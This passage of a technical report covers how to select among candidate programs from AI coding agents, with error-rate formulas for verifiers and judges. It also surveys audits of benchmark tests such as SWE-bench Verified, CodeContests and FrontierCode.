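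1. Average the hidden states at each step separately for the agent's reasoning, its commands and the output it got back.
2. For each of these averages, measure the distance to the nearest saved state from a successful run and to the nearest from a failed run. The margin is the second distance minus the first.
3. Average the margins over the run, with more weight on later steps, and rank the candidates separately for reasoning, commands and output.
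4. Take each candidate's worst rank of the three and average it with the rank from a small trained scorer that also uses hidden states.
5. Keep the better half for testing, and let the ordinary scorer read only those that remain.

This reduced the tokens used for checking DeepSWE from about 1,035,000 per task to 392,000, or 62% fewer. Best@16 went from 59.3% to 60.1%, a difference of about four tasks in 500, which is too small to count as an improvement. For R2E-Gym's agent, checking used 49% fewer tokens and best@16 rose from 46.6% to 47.7%, still below the 49.7% with DeepSWE's scorer.

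The first stage is easy. Among DeepSWE tasks with at least one correct candidate, discarding half of the 16 at random still left a correct one 93.2% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the trained scorer and 97.7% for LatentSift. Han and colleagues also tried keeping the runs with the fewest steps, which gave a best@16 of 58.4% for DeepSWE's agent and 47.6% for R2E-Gym's. This rule is worth trying before a more elaborate filter, since it takes almost no computation and works with models whose hidden states aren't accessible.

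### What to use when

If the task comes with tests that check the requested behavior, it makes sense to run them first. Doing so recovered more than half of the possible gain on all four benchmarks that Galanti and colleagues used. With visible tests and eight tries, their 7-billion-parameter model roughly matched a single try from the 32-billion-parameter model on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench and beat it on the other two, using less than a quarter of the memory. A vote or average log-probability is enough to choose among the candidates that pass.

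A project's existing tests usually pass before a bug is fixed, so an empty patch passes them too. These tests can rule out patches that break something, but a selector needs other evidence to find the patch that fixes the bug.

Generated tests suit functions with clear inputs and outputs when nobody has written tests. If most candidates in a varied pool pass and fail exactly the same tests, that is a sign that the tests provide little basis for choosing among them. He et al. trained a simple predictor on such patterns, together with the candidates' test scores and features of the tests. Without using any hidden tests, the predictor gave a higher risk score to a task with a missed correct program than to a task without one in 85% of comparisons. A team could use something similar to decide which picks a person should review.

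The format in which a model writes tests can matter as much as their content. When Galanti and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B and two compressed versions of it to write tests for LiveCodeBench tasks as one JSON list, the output usually hit the length limit before the list was complete, and at most 2.3% of tasks got usable tests. With a compact format of one line per test, 51% to 98% of tasks got usable tests.

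A trained scorer makes sense for a team that already has thousands of graded runs from its own agent and whose tests are slow or inconclusive. Without that data, a general model with a checklist may do as well. The checklist selector that Raghavendra and colleagues tested on SWE-bench Verified recovered 62% of the possible gain. Pan and colleagues' scorer recovered 51%, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two methods ranked candidates from different agents.

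All of these comparisons should count the tokens used for checking. DeepSWE's full workflow uses enough tokens checking 16 candidates to generate about 19 more. A fair test would therefore compare its best@16 with the best@35 of a selector that uses almost no compute, such as the one that picks the shortest run.

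## Measuring what the selector's errors cost

The recovered share measures how much of the possible gain a selector delivers, but not where it loses the rest. A selector can reject a correct candidate, which does little harm if the pool holds another correct one, or it can accept a wrong candidate and submit it. For a selector that accepts or rejects each candidate separately, such as a set of visible tests or a model's score with a cutoff, an evaluator can calculate best@k from these two error rates on a task with a known chance of success.

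### A labeled pilot

The true positive rate is the chance that the selector accepts a correct candidate, and the false positive rate is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An evaluator can estimate both from a small graded sample:

1. Generate several candidates per task with the same model, prompt and settings as the real system.
2. Run the selector on every candidate and record whether it accepts.
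3. Label every candidate as correct or wrong with a stricter grader than the selector.
4. Divide the number of accepted correct candidates by the number of correct ones, and the number of accepted wrong candidates by the number of wrong ones.

If the selector and the grader are the same tests, the false positive rate is zero by construction and the pilot measures nothing.

Here is an invented pilot with 50 tasks and ten candidates for each.

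| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 130 | 370 | 500 |

The true positive rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 10%. Precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct, is 90 out of 130, or 69.2%. Treating the 500 candidates as independent gives standard errors of 3 points for the true positive rate and 1.5 points for the false positive rate. The actual standard errors are probably larger, because a wrong program that passes the tests is likely to appear again in the same task's pool. Resampling whole tasks and repeating step 4 each time gives a better estimate of them.

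The rates hold only under the pilot's conditions, including the quality of the task descriptions. When He and colleagues added false sentences to the MBPP descriptions, best@64 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 74.7% to 68.7%, while pass@64 did not change. A pilot on clean descriptions would have missed that loss.

### The success formula

Suppose the selector submits a random candidate from those it accepts and declines if it accepts none, which counts as a failure. Write p for the chance that a candidate is correct, and N for the number of candidates, which plays the part of k in best@k. Two more quantities follow from the pilot:

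- a is the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, which is p times the true positive rate.
- s is the chance that the selector accepts a candidate at all, which is a plus (1 − p) times the false positive rate.

With p = 0.2 and the rates above, a = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and s = 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The selector rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)^N, so it submits something with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Every accepted candidate has the same chance a/s of being correct, however many there are, so a random one of them is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying gives

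success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves this and a more general version for pools that mix candidates from several models. Both results assume that the candidates for a task are independent, so a pool full of near-duplicates will do worse than the formula predicts.

| N | Pass@N | Submits a correct candidate | Submits a wrong candidate | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 18.0% | 8.0% | 74.0% |
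| 2 | 36.0% | 31.3% | 13.9% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 53.9% | 23.9% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 65.8% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 69.1% | 30.7% | 0.2% |

Pass@N approaches 100%, but selected success never passes a/s, which is 69.2%.

Both kinds of error contribute to the gap between the two at N = 5, but at N = 20 nearly all of it comes from accepting wrong candidates. Setting the false positive rate to zero in the formula isolates the effect of rejecting correct candidates. At N = 5, these rejections alone lower the 67.2% to 62.9%, and accepting wrong candidates lowers it by another 9 points. At N = 20, rejections lower the result by less than one point, because a pool of 20 usually has several correct candidates, and wrong acceptances lower it by 29.

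The formula also covers a system that generates one candidate at a time and submits the first one the selector accepts, since the candidates are in random order. Without a limit on N, such a system needs 1/s candidates on average, or 3.8 here. In Iyengar's simulation on CodeContests, stopping each task at the first accepted program used 5% to 25% less compute than generating the whole pool, with about the same success rate.

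### One try

At N = 1, the score is 18% with the selector, compared with 20% without one, because the selector rejects one in ten correct candidates and has no other candidate to submit.

At N = 1, a selector that submits a random rejected candidate instead of declining gets back to 20%. At N = 5, this adds only 0.6 points, because it matters only when the selector rejects all five candidates, and few of them are correct in those cases.

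The drop from 32.5% to 25.1% that Iyengar measured on SWE-bench Verified is the same effect on a larger scale. The candidates were single runs of R2E-Gym's agent, and the threshold on the verifier's score was 0.5. Dividing 25.1 by 32.5 gives a true positive rate of about 77%.

### What sets the ceiling

The ceiling a/s can also be written as

ceiling = 1 / (1 + (wrong candidates per correct one) × (false positive rate / true positive rate))

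At p = 0.2 there are four wrong candidates for each correct one, and the false positive rate (10%) is 1/9 of the true positive rate (90%), so the ceiling is 1/(1 + 4/9), or 69.2%. Raising the true positive rate to 100% would lift the ceiling to only 71.4%, while halving the false positive rate would lift it to 81.8%. The estimate of the false positive rate therefore needs to be accurate. If the true rate were 7% instead of 10%, the ceiling would be 76%, and if it were 13%, the ceiling would be 63%.

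The ceiling is lower for harder tasks. With the same selector, it is 8.3% for a task that the system solves once in a hundred tries. Pass@N for that task still approaches 100% as N grows, but long before then the selector will have accepted some of the 99 wrong programs that the system writes for each correct one.

A benchmark's ceiling is the average of its tasks' ceilings, and calculating it from the average p overestimates it. If the system solves half the tasks with probability 0.39 and the other half with probability 0.01, the average p is still 0.2 and best@1 is still 18%, but the ceiling is 46.8% instead of 69.2%.

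*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on hard LiveCodeBench problems, using artificial verifiers that reject 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. If these verifiers accept every correct program, the formula caps the chance of a correct submission at 20%, 25%, 33% and 50%, respectively, for a task with p = 0.2.

Their own method raises p instead. The model writes and trains on practice problems related to the target problem, then attempts the target. They scored each method by the share of correct programs among the accepted ones, which estimates the ceiling, not by best@k. With no verifier, practice raised this share by 35 points, and its lead over the best alternative grew as the verifier got weaker. Practice didn't help when the model almost never solved the problem beforehand.

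The ceiling also affects forecasts. A power law fitted to pilot samples has no ceiling below 100%, so it keeps predicting growth after selected success has leveled off. Iyengar tested forecasts for budgets of up to 8,192 candidates, using a simulated verifier and 32 pilot samples per task. The average error was 7.6 points for the power law and 1.9 points for the success formula. With real tests on CodeContests, the errors were 2.8 points for the power law and 2.1 points for the success formula.

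### Thresholds and top scores

A selector that gives scores has a different pair of error rates at each threshold. Suppose it rates 50% of correct candidates high, 40% medium and 10% low, and rates 2% of wrong candidates high, 8% medium and 90% low. Accepting everything rated medium or better then accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, the same rates as before. The table shows the success rate of four policies when p = 0.2.

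| Policy | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Accept medium or high | 18.0% | 31.3% | 53.9% | 65.8% | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| Accept only high | 10.0% | 18.8% | 39.7% | 61.1% | 78.9% | 86.2% |
| Submit the highest score | 20.0% | 33.3% | 57.9% | 74.7% | 83.5% | 86.2% |

Among the first three policies, the best threshold rises with N. A strict threshold rejects most correct candidates, so few or none may pass from a small pool. In a large pool, some will still pass, along with fewer wrong candidates than with a looser threshold.

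Iyengar found the same pattern with real agent runs. Based on a pilot, a planning program used no threshold for one run per task, a lenient one for two runs and a stricter one for four or more. Averaged over budgets from 1 to 16 runs, its choices scored 0.3 points below the best threshold in hindsight. A fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 2.6 points below, and picking a run at random scored 3.6 points below.

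Submitting the highest-scoring candidate does at least as well as every threshold in the table. The same was true on the agent runs, where it beat the best of three fixed thresholds by 4.4 points at 16 runs. It never declines to submit, so it avoids the loss at N = 1. In a large pool, its success rate is limited by the precision among candidates with the very highest scores, which can be much higher than the precision among all accepted candidates.

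Picking the highest-scoring candidate can also be worse than picking a random accepted one. If two of the scorer's figures are swapped, so that it rates 8% of wrong candidates high and 2% medium, the error rates at the medium threshold don't change, and neither does the 69.2% ceiling for a random accepted candidate. But the ceiling for the highest score falls to 61.0%, because most of the wrong candidates the scorer accepts now get a high rating. Success peaks at 61.6% with 15 candidates and then declines slightly.

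Real scorers vary in the same way. Iyengar tested a score called Weaver, which combines several weak verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, against about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected each answer. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, against 46% to 49% with a single judge call. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports a related reversal, in which search that used a verifier to steer partial solutions beat plain repeated sampling when samples were few but fell behind as their number grew.

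Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that one can't tell from results at small budgets which kind of scorer one has. They use the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Early gains depend on the lenient end of the curve, where the scorer accepts nearly everything. The ceiling depends on the ratio of the two rates at the strict end, where it accepts almost nothing. This ratio is 25 for the first scorer above (50% against 2%) and 6.25 for the altered one. The two ends of the curve hardly constrain each other, so scorers with the same early results can then improve no further or reach near-perfect accuracy. In one of their experiments, two verifiers gave about the same accuracy on a school mathematics question at small budgets but different accuracy at larger ones.

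A pilot can narrow this down only if it has enough wrong candidates to estimate how often they get the highest scores. If the rate is 2%, 400 wrong candidates would include about eight with the highest scores.

Dorner and colleagues also compare submitting the highest-scoring candidate from a fixed pool with drawing candidates until one clears a score threshold. Both methods approach the same accuracy ceiling, but the second reaches a given accuracy with fewer candidates on average. With the scorer in the table, drawing until one clears the threshold takes 8.6 candidates on average and succeeds 86.2% of the time, while submitting the highest-scoring of nine succeeds 72.6% of the time. However, the threshold method takes an unpredictable amount of time per task and is harder to run in parallel.

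### Can a weak model catch a strong one?

In the running example, the weaker model can't get past 69.2% at any budget, so a stronger model that solves the task 75% of the time on one try always beats it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether this happens with real models and tests.

The experiment used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the selector and the extended HumanEval+ and MBPP+ tests as the ground truth. Each model generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Of the programs that passed the original tests, the share that also passed the extended ones is the model's ceiling. The experiment compared these ceilings with the pass@1 of GPT-4o, the strongest model tested.

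Several weaker models had ceilings below GPT-4o's pass@1, so they couldn't match one GPT-4o call even with unlimited tries. Models with lower pass@1 tended to have lower ceilings. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks analyzed, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks. Tasks on which a model never produced a passing program are also a problem, because they leave its ceiling unknown. Stroebl and colleagues generated 1,000 programs per task for Command Light, the weakest model on HumanEval, and many tasks still had no passing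 program.

Even so, retries can sometimes make up for a smaller model. On HumanEval+, Galanti and colleagues' smaller model overtook one try from their larger one, because the gap between them was small enough to close by selecting with the original HumanEval tests. The relevant comparison is always between the stronger model's pass@1 and the weaker model's precision after selection.

### Two error shares that move in opposite directions

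Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models have higher false positive rates. Iyengar reports that stronger models do and presents this as a replication, but the two studies measure different things.

Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is one minus precision, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. The second is the usual false positive rate and the one used in the success formula. On HumanEval, it was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. It rose with pass@1, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models, and the correlation was 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP.

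Both findings can hold at once, as these invented success rates show. The tests accept every correct program.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a program is correct | 10% | 90% |
| Share of wrong programs that the tests accept | 1.5% | 31% |
| Accepted and correct, per 1,000 programs | 100 | 900 |
| Accepted and wrong, per 1,000 programs | 13.5 | 31 |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 11.9% | 3.3% |

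The strong model's mistakes are about 20 times as likely to pass the tests, probably because they tend to be subtle ones that a short test suite misses. But it makes far fewer mistakes, so a program that passes is still more likely to be correct if the strong model wrote it.

Someone deciding whether to submit an accepted program needs the bottom row. Someone replacing the generator needs the second row, because a false positive rate measured on an old, weak model will be much too low for a new one. Combining the strong model's 90% with the weak model's 1.5% false positive rate would put the share of accepted programs that are wrong at 0.2% instead of 3.3%.

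Adjusting a scorer's threshold can fix part of the problem, though tests that only pass or fail have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score mathematics answers from a large and a small Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the large model's wrong answers more often than the small one's. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would produce.

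### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

Best@k gives zero to both a wrong submission and a refusal, although a wrong submission usually does more harm. If a correct submission earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong submission loses C points, an accepted candidate is worth submitting only if its probability of being correct is above C/(1 + C). This threshold is 50% when C = 1 and 80% when C = 4.

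In the running example, where precision is 69.2%, each new candidate adds value on average if C is below 2.25, however many the selector has already rejected. If C is above 2.25, each new candidate loses value on average, and the best number of tries is zero. So on a single task with a known p, the best policy is either to keep generating candidates until the selector accepts one or not to start.

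When a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, the best number of tries is finite. Stroebl and colleagues show this by modeling two kinds of task, using figures from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. Llama solves 58% of tasks with probability 0.87 and the other 42% with probability 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows the outcomes and the score per 100 tasks, calculated from these figures.

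| Tries allowed | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score if C = 1 | Score if C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 44.9 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 47.2 | −4.3 |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% | 44.5 | −31.3 |
| 20 | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0.0% | 43.2 | −41.9 |

The success rate rises with every added try in the table, but the score peaks at two tries when C = 1 and at one try when C = 4. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. Hard tasks make up 42% of all tasks, 83% of those where the tests have rejected one program, and 97% of those where they have rejected two. Only 37% of the accepted programs on hard tasks are correct, so later tries mostly turn refusals into wrong answers.

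Stroebl and colleagues also measured this without the two-type model. For each HumanEval task, they shuffled 200 real programs 1,000 times, each time submitting the first that passed the original tests within K tries and scoring it with the extended tests. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a right one, the best K was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tried. They set no penalty for computing, so the limit came entirely from wrong answers. In the two-type model, using each language model's own figures, a penalty of ten times the reward made the best K zero for almost every language model.

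When a wrong answer cost less, the best K varied a lot between models. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply with K for Llama 3.1 70B and only gradually for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They also don't know what a wrong answer costs in any real deployment, so a team has to supply that figure itself and should use its own pilot to find K.

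### Asking the judge again

Taking the majority of several verdicts from a language-model judge can make up for the unreliability of a single one. If a judge accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, and its errors are independent, a majority of three calls accepts 97.2% of correct candidates and 2.8% of wrong ones. In the running example, this raises the ceiling from 69.2% to 89.7%.

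Real judges make correlated errors. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, treating each call as a request to one of the eight chosen at random. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote over several calls is more likely to accept such answers than a single call is.

| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
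|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct answers | multiplied by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.07 |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | multiplied by 1.05 | multiplied by 0.75 |
| Change in selected success, N = 4 to 64 | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

More calls raise the ceiling if the acceptance rate for correct answers grows by a larger factor than the rate for wrong answers, and lower it if the opposite happens. Iyengar gives an example in which the ceiling falls. Suppose 60% of wrong answers fool a judge on three calls out of four, and the other 40% fool it on one call in twenty. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a majority of very many calls accepts 60%. If the judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers on every call, repeated calls leave that rate at 90%. With p = 0.4, the ceiling then drops from 56% to 50%.

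These calls also take compute that could have gone to more candidates. When each call took as much compute as generating an answer, the plan that devoted the most to judging was never the best on either benchmark. One call per answer scored within 0.1 points of the best plan on MATH-500 and 2.6 points below it on GPQA.

An evaluator can check for correlated errors by running the judge several times on each pilot candidate and counting how often it accepts each wrong one. If the judge accepts most of these wrong candidates either never or nearly every time, more judge calls will help little or not at all, and a different kind of evidence, such as running the code, is a better use of the budget.

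The pilot should also keep the error rates for each task separate. On GPQA, the judges' acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers varied with the difficulty of the question. Iyengar first used one pair of error rates for the whole benchmark and forecast a 10-point gain from nine calls at N = 64. The actual gain was 4.8 points. Applying the formula to each pilot question with its own measured rates, then averaging the results, gave a forecast of 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, where the model verifier was more lenient on easy bugs, letting the rates vary by task cut the average forecast error from 5.4 points to 2.7.

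## Checking the tests that grade

A selector's error rates come from comparing its verdicts with those of a stricter grader. So far this report has treated the grader as always correct, but graders make mistakes too. Pass@k is computed from the grader's verdicts, so tests that accept wrong programs raise it, and tests that reject correct ones lower it.

### How false passes add up

Suppose a system solves a task on 5% of its tries, and the tests accept 3% of its wrong programs. A single try then passes with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03, or 7.9%. The last column of the table is for a task the system never solves.

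| k | True pass@k | Reported pass@k | Reported pass@k, impossible task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 7.9% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 33.6% | 14.1% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 55.8% | 26.3% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 80.5% | 45.6% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 100.0% | 95.2% |

On the 5% task, the error peaks at about 17 points around k = 15, then shrinks because larger samples usually include a correct candidate anyway. On the impossible task, the error keeps growing with k, and at k = 100 the benchmark would almost always wrongly count the task as solved. Gains at large k come mostly from the hardest tasks, where false passes also distort the score most.

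The 95.2% depends on every task having equally lenient tests. If one task in ten had tests that accept 30% of wrong programs and the others accepted none, the average would still be 3%, but only about 10% of impossible tasks would count as solved at k = 100. An evaluator therefore needs to know both the average error rate and which tasks have weak tests.

False passes also make selectors look worse than they are. An ideal selector would find a correct candidate whenever the pool contains one and otherwise pick at random. With ten candidates on the 5% task, the tests would pass 41.9% of its picks, compared with a reported pass@1 of 7.9% and pass@10 of 55.8%. Its recovered share would be 71%, and the missing 29% would be due entirely to wrong programs that the tests accepted.

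### Audits that added tests

DeepMind's researchers checked for false passes by hand when they built CodeContests, the dataset for AlphaCode. They took 50 problems that a one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. With the original tests, about 12 per problem, 62% of these programs were wrong. They then altered test inputs to make new ones, and kept those for which a set of correct human submissions all gave the same output. With about 200 tests per problem, the share of wrong programs fell to 4%. The 62% rate was high partly because the model was weak and had up to a million tries per problem.

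HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the stricter graders in several experiments above, come from a similar project on short Python functions, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023). Its tool, EvalPlus, starts with inputs written by a language model and changes them according to their type, for example by removing or repeating a list item. A reference solution supplies the expected outputs. HumanEval+ has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. Across 26 models, the new tests cut pass@1 by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%, which fits the pattern in the table.

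EvalPlus can't add tests to a large project because it has no way to work out where they belong. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, gave that job to GPT-4o and applied it to patches from the public SWE-bench leaderboards:

1. Take the patches that pass the original tests.
2. Have GPT-4o read the bug report, the existing tests and the project's code, and choose the file, function and lines where new tests should go.
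3. Have it write the tests, then run them on the project with the original human fix and again with the agent's patch.
4. If the results differ, two of the researchers decide whether the original tests missed something.

In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values in x and y. The original test removed x and y values only from the same rows. An agent's patch passed the test but raised an error when only x had missing values.

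Yu and colleagues also found an error in how SWE-bench reads test results. Its short text-matching program misread log entries that ran over two lines, and once recorded "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Correcting the error exposed more patches that should have failed.

| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with weak tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Wrong patches among those that had passed these tasks | 170 of 599 | 92 of 584 |
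| Wrong patches exposed by reading the log correctly | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong patches in total, without double counting | 176 | 169 |
| Agents whose leaderboard rank changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |
| Average loss per agent (calculated) | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |

The average losses are small, even though some ranks changed. On SWE-bench Verified, Amazon's agent led with 55.0% and an agent called devlo followed with 54.2%. After the corrections, both had 53.6%. The original lead was 0.8 points, or four tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues typically found a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of the same agent, so the lead was not strong evidence that Amazon's agent was better.

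The true number of wrong patches is probably higher. UTBoost can only examine tasks that at least one agent has passed, and it misses any error that GPT-4o's tests don't trigger. It also relies on the human fix as its reference.

Another kind of audit compares candidate programs with each other. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to find inputs on which two programs for the same contest problem give different outputs. If the benchmark labels both programs correct and the problem allows only one correct output for each input, at least one label must be wrong.

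In their example problem, you repeatedly remove two neighboring numbers from a list and score the difference between them, aiming for the highest total. For the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, two programs labeled correct gave different answers, 159 and 167. The right answer is 159. Removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79 gives 21 + 61 + 77 = 159, and no other order does better. The second program ignored part of the rule that the numbers must be neighbors. Ma and colleagues describe only this one case, so it shows that the method can find false passes but not how common they are in contest benchmarks.

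### Tests that reject correct programs

If tests rejected a random fifth of correct programs, retries would soon make up for it. On the 5% task, pass@10 would drop from 40.1% to 33.5%, but pass@100 only from 99.4% to 98.3%. In practice, tests tend to reject correct programs for a consistent reason, such as requiring a function name that the task description never mentions. Every correct candidate may then fail, leaving the task unsolved however large k is. If a tenth of a benchmark's tasks are like this, pass@k can't go above 90%.

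The need to check tests was the main reason for creating SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three of them rated each task, and a serious objection from any one was enough to exclude it. They flagged 61.1% of tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. One scikit-learn test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

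Some bad tasks survived the screening. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) checked by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 of them invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a larger audit, published in February. It covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

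- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test file for the pylint project imports a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so many valid solutions fail before the tests even start.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One sympy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
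- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies to the tasks a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are most likely, but people sometimes quote it for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. That is still well above Brand and Denain's estimate, though both figures depend on how strict the reviewers were. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives the 5% to 10% figure.

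If those 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, but GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included a recollection that Django, the project in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1. A pass on such a task may therefore be evidence that the model saw the fix in training.

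OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In the audit behind OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated those tasks under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken ones. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, found 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

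This audit looked for both unfair tests and missing tests. The engineers named tests that miss incomplete fixes as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Reviewers can often spot an unfair test from a single failed attempt, but to spot a missing test they have to think of a case that nobody tested. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the real percentages could be higher.

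### What a maintainer would merge

A patch can pass good tests and still be one that the project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into its code, would reject. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested how often this happens. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, including 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing who had written which.

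The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them years earlier. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests, compared with 35 points without it. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

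The size of the adjustment is uncertain because the 68% is based on 47 human fixes. Its standard error is about 7 points, which METR's error bars leave out. The gap also mixes two kinds of rejection. Some patches were false passes because they didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Those flaws matter to a maintainer, but the patches aren't false passes if "correct" only means that the program behaves as it should.

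The conditions also differed somewhat from those of a real project. The agents got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR leaves open the possibility that better prompting could close the gap.

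To check whether the tests reject valid patches, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks. They found a valid patch for only one task. This is consistent with OpenAI's 59.4%, because patches that fail unfair tests can also be wrong. The sample is also small, and one task in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of a benchmark that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built around the maintainer's decision. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria. Some criteria are ordinary tests. Where a valid solution might use different names, a language model adapts the tests to fit it, which deals with the get_annotation problem. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail. Language models also review the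 style and scope of each patch. A patch scores zero if it misses any "blocker", a requirement the maintainer would insist on.

One FrontierCode task requires a single function that prints all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function but used it only for the first line of a long warning, printing the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is the same either way, so the code would pass a test that checked only the output. The code fails the task because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

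The task authors check their own criteria in a way worth copying. Each author writes a deliberately lazy or wrong solution and tries to get it accepted, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and sees whether it gets rejected. Lu and colleagues describe the benefit in one place as an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, and in another as 81% fewer misclassifications of either kind than other leading benchmarks. Outsiders can't check either claim, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version of the benchmark "Not enough info".

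Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Here are the scores of the three systems from the CWE-bench table in the first section:

| Version | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 54.6% | 53.3% | 43.9% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% | 42.8% | 19.3% |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% on version 2.0 for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. All of these scores are weighted averages with partial credit, whereas a pass@1 figure would be the share of patches that meet every blocker. Stricter grading alone can't explain the lower scores on version 2.0, because the tasks changed too.

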